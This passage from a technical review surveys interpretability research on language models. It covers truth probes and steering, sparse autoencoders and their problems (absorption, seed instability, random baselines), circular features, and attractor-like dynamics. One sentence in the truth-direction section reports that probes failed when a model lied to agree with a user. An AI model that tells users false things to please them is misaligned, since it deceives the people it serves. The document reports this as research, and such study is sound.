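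In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. In Garg's baseline, a classifier that saw only the wording reached 0.97 to 0.99 within the number datasets, so a probe's success there is weak evidence that it reads anything beyond the wording. On the translations, the same kind of classifier fell to chance, at 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. The probes were therefore reading something more general than the wording of the number statements.

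Marks and Tegmark then shifted the activity along the directions they had found. Besides logistic probes, they used a simpler method that subtracts the average pattern for false statements from the average for true ones. The two methods can give different directions. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to a pattern and formality adds (1, 1). A probe can read truth along (1, −1), where the effect of formality cancels out. But adding (1, −1) to a pattern adds two units of truth and removes one of formality. If formality is equally common in true and false statements, the difference between the averages points along (1, 0), the direction of truth alone.

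They measured an intervention by the change in the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements as confidently true as real true ones, or the reverse. If the gap averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, an intervention that raises the first figure to 0.42 scores 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model on Spanish translations, with directions from other kinds of text:

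| Source of the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City statements and their negations | Difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

*MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, reports scores of 0.88 and 0.98 from a rerun of the middle row. The logistic direction did much better in the 70-billion-parameter model, with scores of 0.61 and 1.00.

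These interventions show that changing activity along a direction is enough to change the model's verdict, but not that the model normally uses that direction to reach its verdict. Jiang cites earlier work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention produced the expected output through an otherwise dormant pathway.

### Truth, likelihood and common belief

The direction in the last row of the table is a problem for the label "truth". It came from text with no factual claims, which ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. It still had a large effect on verdicts about translations, where truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain the effect, because the corresponding probes were poor at classifying statements in general.

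Negated statements help to separate truth from likelihood. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigned "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. For negated statements about translations, the correlation between truth and likelihood was −0.89. Probes trained on likelihood did worse than chance on datasets of this kind, whereas Garg reports accuracies of 0.96 to 0.99 for truth probes trained on city statements and their negations. The truth probes therefore can't be detecting likelihood alone. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their statements were uncontroversial and so could not separate truth from common belief.

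*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take that alternative seriously. It proposes that models learn to track truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore predict the next claim better.

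In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. The networks first memorised the correct pairs and later developed a linear separation between true and false sequences. But "correct" meant only the attribute that usually followed the subject in training. If most of the training text had repeated the same myth, the networks would have classed it as true. The experiment shows that a useful truth direction can arise from text alone, though it doesn't establish that large models acquire theirs this way.

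More recent work also casts doubt on a single direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises earlier findings that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which depends on whether a statement is negated. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77, but deleting the probe's direction did not restore the true answer in any of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it. Deleting a direction associated with the false answer restored the true answer in 11 of them. The test is small, but it shows that the probe's direction was a poor means of correcting the model. By Jiang's argument, it does not show that the model does not use the information the probe read.

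Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to a subject. They trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but failed almost completely when the model lied to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one, so a general direction did exist.

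However, steering the model by moving its activity along the subject-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while moving the activity along the general direction made performance slightly worse. This does not necessarily conflict with Marks and Tegmark's results, because their successful interventions carried over only between simple kinds of factual statement. But the general direction may not be one that the model uses to produce true answers, even though it is the best candidate for the label "truth" because it classifies the widest range of statements.

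## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has thought to label. A researcher who doesn't know which properties a model represents can instead break activation patterns into parts and then name the parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this reverse engineering and divides it into three steps: decompose the network, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Single units and attention heads, the components of an attention module, both make poor parts because they often respond to several unrelated things. The standard alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activation patterns from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary.

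### What counts as a feature

Barez and colleagues count a structure in activation space as a feature only if it predicts a concept and also affects what the model does, so identifying a feature takes evidence from both probes and interventions. A concept may have more than one such structure. For example, researchers have found a direction that changes how likely a model is to refuse requests, but other structures may also contribute to refusal.

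The linear representation hypothesis holds that these structures are directions. If **f** is a direction of length 1 for kitchens, then **f** · **h** measures how strongly the activation pattern **h** expresses "kitchen", and adding a multiple of **f** to **h** pushes the model's output towards kitchens. In the strong version, every concept has such a direction, and any activation pattern is roughly a weighted sum of them:

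**h** ≈ a₁**f**₁ + a₂**f**₂ + … + aₘ**f**ₘ

The weak version covers only some concepts. The success of linear probes and steering supports it, but the strong version has counterexamples, such as the circular features described below.

### More features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model has many more features than its activation space has dimensions. Each feature has a direction in that space, and its reading is the dot product of the activation pattern with that direction. The directions can't all be at right angles, so each feature affects the readings of others. For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

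| Active features | Activation pattern | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only one feature is active, setting negative readings to zero recovers it exactly. If two are active, this still identifies the right pair but gives each feature only half its true strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

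Features interfere less with one another in spaces with more dimensions. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.016 in size. If 20 other features are active at strength 1, they typically shift a feature's reading by about 0.07, which is small compared with the reading of 1 when that feature is present.

Superposition would explain why single units respond to unrelated things, since many directions have to share each unit. But Barez and colleagues note that units can respond this way even when a network has no more features than units, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features without superposition. Finding such units or features therefore doesn't prove the superposition hypothesis.

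### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation pattern **h** into a list **z** with one number for each dictionary entry, and the decoder tries to rebuild **h** from that list:

**z** = ReLU(W_enc **h** + **b**_enc)

**ĥ** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one dictionary entry, and **z** gives the strength of each entry. The dictionary is usually several times larger than the activation space. Training minimises

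loss = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

averaged over activation patterns from a large collection of text. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt pattern, and the second penalises activity in the list, so the autoencoder learns to use few entries at a time. Designers usually fix the length of each column at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking every number in **z** and lengthening the columns to compensate, without using any fewer entries.

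The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose a pattern consists of one entry at strength 1. If the autoencoder assigns that entry strength z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the assigned strength is 0.9. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A Top-k autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each entry and leaves any value above it unchanged.

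Researchers often call every dictionary entry a feature, but training the autoencoder doesn't test whether an entry meets either part of Barez and colleagues' definition.

### From entry to label

Researchers label an entry much as they label a hidden unit, from the passages where it is most active. With tens of thousands of entries, nobody can read all the passages, so a language model reads them and writes a short description. One way to score the description is to give it to a language model with a mixture of passages and have the model pick out those in which the entry is active. Researchers can then test the label by setting the entry to zero or raising it.

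The passages with the highest activity can be misleading because they show what an entry responds to most strongly, but not what it responds to weakly or which relevant passages it misses. For example, an entry whose top passages all describe kitchens may still be inactive for half the passages about kitchens in the collection.

The best-known labelled feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on activity from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. One was active when text mentioned the bridge, in English and several other languages, and when the model processed pictures of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal activity, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic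 briefly let the public talk to a version that mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer.

This was good evidence that the entry responded to the bridge itself rather than to particular words, and that it could affect the output. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside the model's usual operating range, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the model relies on the entry in an ordinary conversation about San Francisco. It also doesn't show whether other entries carry information about the bridge.

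Later methods extend the approach to computation. A transcoder predicts a multi-layer perceptron's output from its input, so its entries describe what that component does rather than what one layer contains. Crosscoders use one dictionary for several layers, or for two models that are being compared. Cross-layer transcoders help researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in later ones. According to Barez and colleagues, newer autoencoders reconstruct activation patterns more accurately with the same number of active entries, but this does not reliably improve their performance on practical tasks.

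### Splitting, combining and absorbing

Larger dictionaries add features that smaller ones missed, but some entries also split. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, which became three entries in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. If features were a model's natural units, the larger dictionary should contain the same features as the smaller one, plus any that were missing.

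Splitting a broad category into narrow ones need not be a problem, since a researcher may want either. Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary was complete and had indivisible entries. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Entries unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved its accuracy when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. One such entry was for the phrase "make sure".

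The larger entries could also be divided. The researchers trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 entries, and it rebuilt each from about four more basic ones. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model chose the right original entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown was incomplete.

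The penalty on activity encourages these combinations. In the three-feature example, suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together. A larger dictionary can add a fourth entry whose direction, (0.5, 0.87), is the sum of their directions. A pattern with both features then has readings of 0.5, 0.5, −1 and 1. With a threshold of 0.75, only the fourth entry is active, and it rebuilds the pattern exactly. The dictionary is more accurate and uses fewer entries at a time, but the entry for feature 1 is now inactive in some cases where feature 1 is present.

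*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that feature absorption happens whenever one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". If the two features have directions at right angles and strength 1, separate entries for them add 2 to the sum in the sparsity penalty. A single entry pointing between them can rebuild the same pattern at strength √2, which adds about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors letting the "short" entry absorb the direction for "starts with S" and leaving the general entry off for that word.

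"A is for Absorption" examines a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive for "short", which the model could spell. A feature for "short" was active instead. Compared with the general feature, its direction was only about a fifth as similar to that of a linear probe for the letter S. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter, but this had no significant effect once the probe's direction was removed from the feature.

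Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the dictionary's size or the number of active entries did not eliminate it. None of the Gemma autoencoders detected first letters as well as a linear probe did. The study's measure probably undercounts absorption, because it counts only cases where the general entry is completely off and one other entry has a much larger effect than the rest.

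A kitchen entry could fail in the same way if an entry for ships' galleys absorbed the kitchen direction. The kitchen entry would then not activate for galleys, even though the model treats them as kitchens. Someone who looked only at the kitchen entry would mistake this gap in the dictionary for a failure of the model to recognise galleys as kitchens.

Designers of newer autoencoders measure absorption directly. *Tree SAE* (2026), which organises features into hierarchies, uses the first-letter test. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

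### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They paired each entry in one dictionary with a partner in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. An entry counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave it the same partner and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

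For Pythia 160M, a small research model, the two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42 per cent of their entries. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries, they shared 30 per cent. Across nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of entries appeared in only one dictionary. Many of these had accurate descriptions, so an accurate description does not mean that another run would find the same entry.

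Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found more overlap in a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. About 52 per cent of entries were stable, with a match in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose had found less overlap between larger dictionaries.

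Removing stable entries damaged the rebuilt patterns and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones did, even though the researchers removed four unstable entries for every stable one. They used that ratio because unstable entries were active less than half as often. Descriptions of stable entries mentioned phrases or groups of related meanings more often than descriptions of unstable entries, which often mentioned fragments of words.

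The unstable entries occupied a similar region of activation space from one seed to the next, and this region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable entries occupied. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that if many features share a few dimensions, different sets of directions can describe them almost equally well. They tested the idea on artificial data with 80 features spread across a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to a plane. Autoencoders found nearly all of the 80 in every run, but a typical entry in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in a real model.

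### Random baselines

A label might also describe the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on copies with randomized weights. A language model described 100 entries from each autoencoder, then judged whether highlighted words in new passages fitted each description.

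The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had similar scores. The difference was clearer in small models. Scores fell to about chance in a control condition that gave each occurrence of a word a new random input vector.

Even in a random network, the word "kettle" normally starts with the same vector each time, and the layers may preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find. An entry that is active for "kettle" would then get an accurate description, though the network has learned nothing about kettles. Entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models, but not in the random ones. The scores measure how well a description fits an entry, not whether the entry reflects anything the model has learned.

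*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with three versions, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, in which some parts stay at or near their random starting values. The first version freezes the decoder directions, and the second freezes the encoder weights. The third lets each decoder direction move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or higher.

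| Measure | Ordinary autoencoders | Constrained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of rebuilt patterns | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Fit of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Ordinary training hardly improved the scores that researchers use to show that a dictionary is meaningful. However, the third version still had plenty of room to learn, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component of 0.6 along some new direction. Scores close to those of ordinary autoencoders therefore show that the tests barely distinguish the two kinds of dictionary, but not that learned directions are no better than random ones.

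Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Each of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all common ones, while a Top-k autoencoder recovered 43 per cent. If real models are similar, a dictionary is least likely to include rare things such as galleys and field kitchens, which often show how far a concept extends.

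### Circles and curves

Some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another.

Latitude and longitude might be two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A circle of radius 1 is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other (when the first is 1, the second must be 0) and both are active at most points.

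Researchers found circular patterns representing days and months in language models' activations. They grouped sparse autoencoder dictionary entries with similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many entries, each active over a short stretch, so that only a few are active at once. A list of labels such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" would miss the order of the days, which the model uses. Seven days around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103 degrees. The researchers intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them to answer questions about adding days or months.

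Other researchers have reported helices for numbers and arrangements of colours that match human perception. Every point on such a curve might represent a value of the concept, so the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might mean Monday night. Engels and colleagues found that mentioning an early or late time moved a day's pattern towards the previous or next day.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this reading on Llama 3.1 8B by moving the activity for a day around the circle in equal steps in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them. Mentioning a clock time moved a pattern by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as a clock time did.

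The team then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activity halfway to the next day on the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but a change of the same size off the circle shifted the prediction by one or two hours. Across tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activity patterns formed seven clusters with few patterns between them. The model does represent the order of the days, but the points between them do not represent times of day. Curves for other concepts, such as numbers and colours, need their own tests because the points between their values may be meaningful.

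### Units that respond to absence

A unit can also become more active because something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. They studied image classifiers, which can recognise an Irish setter by the presence of a setter's long snout and feet and the absence of snouts typical of other breeds.

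A concept can lower a unit's activation if the unit has a negative weight from whatever detects the concept and a positive input from somewhere else. Suppose a unit receives +1 if a room has a bed and −1 if it has an oven. Its activation is 1 for a bedroom without an oven and 0 for a one-room flat with both. The passages or images that activate it most will show beds but no ovens, so a researcher who looks only at them would probably label the unit "bed" and miss that ovens lower its activation.

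Hesse and colleagues suggest looking for the inputs that reduce a unit's activation most, measured before a function such as ReLU sets negative values to zero. They also trace how images of other breeds affect the score for "Irish setter", because the features that lower the score rarely appear in pictures of setters. They studied single units, but units and dictionary entries are both usually labelled from the inputs that activate them most, which misses the inputs that reduce activation.

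### Imperfect but useful dictionaries

Many researchers who report these problems still think the method is worth using. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses. On this view, a dictionary can be incomplete and depend on the random seed, yet still identify structure that affects what the model does.

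There is good evidence that autoencoder entries can reflect what a model has learned. Engels and colleagues used them to find circular representations of days and months without labelled texts, and separate interventions supported the finding. Even in the case of absorption, the "short" entry carried information that the model used to spell the word, so the label described only part of what the entry did. Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions of the entries could still score well, but few entries reappeared across seeds. The stable entries in the trained model therefore reflect something it learned.

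Successful steering is weaker evidence for any single entry, since Korznikov and colleagues' constrained dictionaries changed outputs as precisely as ordinary ones did. Attributing a concept to a group of entries, or to the region they span, is therefore safer than attributing it to one entry with a suitable name. A researcher with a "kitchen" entry can check that it reappears with other seeds but not in a random copy of the model, and can use a probe to look for kitchens that the entry misses. Gerasimov and colleagues collected entries from several runs and built new dictionaries from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed GPT-2's activity almost as accurately as an ordinary one. The procedure requires training several autoencoders, and it does not rule out absorption, since every run could leave the same gap in the same entry.

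## Stable patterns in language models, compared with features and probes

The room network of 1986 reached its default kitchen by updating 40 units until none of them changed. A transformer has no such process, but several recent papers say that language models have attractors. Across these papers, the word can mean that prompts about the same subject produce similar activity at some layer, that activity moves back towards its usual course after a researcher disturbs it, or that a model that keeps rewriting its own output ends up with the same few texts. None of these implies another. For example, prompts about Narnia might produce similar activity at layer 24 even if that activity would not return to its usual course after a small disturbance at layer 20.

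*Chaos in reason* (2026), which treats language models as dynamical systems, distinguishes two paths that activity can take. The vertical path follows one token through the layers, and the horizontal path follows one layer from each new token to the next. Each layer has its own weights, so every step on the vertical path applies a different function. The room network applied the same rule at every step, so a pattern that the rule left unchanged would stay the same forever. In a transformer, layer 13 can change a pattern that layer 12 would leave unchanged. The horizontal path repeats one function, the whole model, but the text grows by a token each time.

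### Prompts that converge at one layer

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, ran 28 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, seven each about The Lord of the Rings, Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter. Prompts about the same world, such as a question about Gandalf and one about Mount Doom, shared almost no keywords. At layer 24 of 32, the model's activity on these prompts still formed four groups, one for each world.

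To choose a layer, the researchers averaged the activity for each subject, then looked for the layer where the averages were furthest apart relative to the scatter around them. The best layer depended on the kind of subject and on the model:

| Kind of subject | Layer in Llama 3.1 8B | Layer in Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic tasks | 16 | 14 |
| Literature | 18 | 23 |
| Programming languages | 19 | 22 |
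| Fictional worlds | 24 | – |
| Natural languages | 27 | – |

In practice, Chytas and Singh's attractor is the average activity for a subject at its layer. These averages reflect more than the words of the prompts. When the researchers passed the Lord of the Rings average through the model's final layer, the tokens it favoured included "Auckland" and "NZ", although the prompts had not mentioned New Zealand, where the films were made. The Narnia average favoured "Tolkien", who did not write the Narnia books, so this average seems to represent something broader, such as British fantasy.

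The number of groups also depended on the prompts. English sentences from two datasets with different styles formed two groups, and arithmetic examples grouped first by number of digits. As with Kolen's clusters, what each group represents depends on how finely a researcher divides the patterns.

The averages are useful for steering. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 cut the toxicity score of Llama 2 7B's rewritten sentences from 71.6 to 37.7, though their overlap with human rewrites also fell, from 73.2 to 61.3. But steering along an average requires only that the direction affects the output. Marks and Tegmark also derived their truth directions from averages, without needing to assume that the directions led to an attractor.

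### A map that must have a fixed point

Chytas and Singh's argument for true attractors relies on contractive maps. A map is contractive if it always brings two points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. For a pattern **v**, they used maps of the form

φ(**v**) = M**v** + **t**

where M is a matrix and **t** a list of numbers. With a single number, an example is φ(v) = 0.5v + 3. Starting from 0, repeated use gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on. Starting from 10, it gives 8, 7, 6.5 and so on. Both sequences approach 6, which the map leaves unchanged.

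For each concept, the researchers fitted a separate map and number of repetitions to best carry the prompts' activity from layer 0 to the chosen layer. They required M to be contractive. Every contractive map of this form has exactly one fixed point, so the procedure would produce an attractor for any set of prompts, even a random one. The fit might be worse for a random set, but a good fit mainly reflects a tight cluster, because if M is all zeros, the map sends every prompt to **t** in one step, and **t** can be the cluster's average.

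Because a contractive map can't have more than one fixed point, Narnia and Star Wars need separate maps, even though the model uses the same layers for both. A researcher therefore has to know a prompt's subject before choosing a map, and there is no map for a prompt about both subjects, such as one about a Jedi in Narnia. In the room network, by contrast, one set of weights produced all five peaks, and the clue determined which one the network reached.

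Patterns can also converge in direction without any contraction. Suppose two prompts have the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer adds a topic vector of (10, 10) to both. Their cosine similarity, the measure that Chytas and Singh used to choose layers, rises from 0 to 0.995. But the patterns are still 1.41 apart, and the layer would not shrink a disturbance to either one. The findings are good evidence that activity clusters by topic, but testing whether anything pulls it there requires disturbing the activity.

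### Recovery after a disturbance

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found the two directions along which the activity of Llama 3.1 8B varied most across many texts and layers. In the plane of these two directions, the model's activity on 1,000 texts followed much the same curved path from the first layer to the last. They then took one sentence, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", moved its activity to points on a grid in this plane, and followed it through the next few layers.

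The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but in its results, activity recovered best after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23. After changes at layer 0, activity often ended far from the usual path. Changes at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect, which is unsurprising because the model has almost no layers left to correct them.

The test used one sentence, and each replacement pattern kept only two of the original 4,096 dimensions. Activity that returns to the usual path in this plane has become typical of its layer, but it does not necessarily represent what it did before. Fernando and Guitchounts call the effect "akin to a pseudo-attractor".

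Smaller disturbances reveal more detail. If a researcher gradually rotates an activation pattern in an early layer, activity near the end of the model barely changes at first, then changes quickly. The initial range with little change is an activation plateau, like those Gupta and colleagues found around the days of the week.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, investigated how plateaus relate to features. They obtained candidate directions from matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and measured how far they had to rotate a pattern along each direction to leave the plateau. They then tried mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the amounts of change along the two, each as a fraction of the amount that is enough by itself. The edge of the plateau fitted the curve

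xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the change matters. If p is larger, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a change along one direction.

The median p was 2.30 for directions from matched sentences, 2.19 for entries from a sparse autoencoder and about 2.0 for random directions. The result for matched sentences held in six models. The effect is small, though consistent. With p at 2.30, an even mixture of directions has to be about 5 per cent larger than a single direction to have the same effect. Unexpectedly, this means that on a plateau, where activity resists change, it resists slightly less along a feature than along a mixture.

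Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the model may be correcting interference between features that share the same dimensions. They acknowledge that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness unrelated to features. In preliminary searches, they found directions with a high p that did not behave like features.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped larger regions. They rotated a pattern through a full circle at constant length and passed every point on the circle through several layers. They called a region a basin if the layers compressed it, so that neighbouring points came out bunched together. Two patterns from real text usually had a barrier between them, where the layers stretched the space. Artificial patterns with similar overall statistics tended to share one basin, but they began to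 behave more like real ones as they passed through more layers.

In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the activity at the first token of the answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activity at later tokens stayed in that basin without further intervention. This looks like an attractor, but the later tokens followed text that already began as a refusal, and that text alone could have kept the activity there.

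These basins are the nearest thing in a transformer to the peaks of the room network, but compression over a few layers brings patterns closer together without taking them to a fixed point. A basin might also belong to a particular token rather than to a concept, since barriers separate the patterns of unrelated pieces of text. To represent the concept of a kitchen, a basin would have to contain the patterns for passages about kitchens with quite different wording and exclude those for passages about offices. Finlayson and colleagues tested languages and refusal, not subjects like these. They also removed the preceding text in many experiments to isolate the effect of the feedforward layers, so those results may not describe a model reading a whole passage.

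### Loops through the output

A language model runs repeatedly when someone feeds its output back to it. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a sentence and then keep paraphrasing the result, for 15 rounds. Each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. One sentence alternated between forms that began "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" and "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection".

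They measured the cycle as

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round *i* and d is the share of the text that one would have to edit to turn one version into the other. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. A high score doesn't prove that there is a cycle, because a model that returned its input unchanged would score 1. The better evidence is that versions two rounds apart were more alike than consecutive ones.

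The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched prompts or models from round to round. This makes it robust, but also weak evidence about the internal activity of any one model. The researchers measured texts, not activations. Their cycles show a preference for certain wordings, while the topic of the sentence stays the same because the task requires it.

Other loops behave differently. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes some that converge, some that oscillate and some that wander, and tests how firmly a loop stays in its basin when the text is altered. Ordinary generation is also a loop, since the model reads each token it has produced. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), changing the activity at a single step turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 87.5 per cent of cases. But single-step corrections at layer 20 worked at most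 29.2 per cent of the time, and reliable recovery needed changes over several steps. The paper concludes that false answers have the deeper basin, but a wrong word also stays in the text that the model reads at every later step, and that alone would make errors hard to reverse.

Some papers infer basins from clusters alone. In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Li (2025) grouped the final-layer activity at successive tokens into clusters and interpreted the clusters as attractor basins. The clusters were fairly distinct, with an average separation score of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, and tended to be better separated when the text was more predictable. The researchers state that they infer the underlying landscape from the model's behaviour rather than derive it from the weights. Because they did not disturb the activity, their basins cannot be distinguished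 from Shea's clusters.

### Attention as one step of a Hopfield network

There is also an exact mathematical link between transformers and networks that settle. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a newer kind of Hopfield network whose stored patterns and current state are lists of ordinary numbers. If the columns of X are the stored patterns and **ξ** is the current state, the update rule is

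**ξ**_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ**ξ**)

The product Xᵀ**ξ** measures how well each stored pattern matches the state. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with the best matches weighted most heavily, and the new state is the weighted average of the stored patterns. Repeating the update never raises the energy

E = ½‖**ξ**‖² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β **x**ᵢ · **ξ**) + constant

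where **x**ᵢ is one stored pattern.

The number β controls how selective the average is. Suppose the network stores (1, 0) for a kitchen and (0, 1) for an office, and starts at (0.7, 0.3). With β = 10, one update gives (0.98, 0.02), and the state then stays close to the kitchen pattern. With β = 1, the first update gives (0.60, 0.40), and later ones approach (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two stored patterns. If several stored patterns are similar, such as those for different kitchens, the state can settle near their average, which resembles a pattern for kitchens in general.

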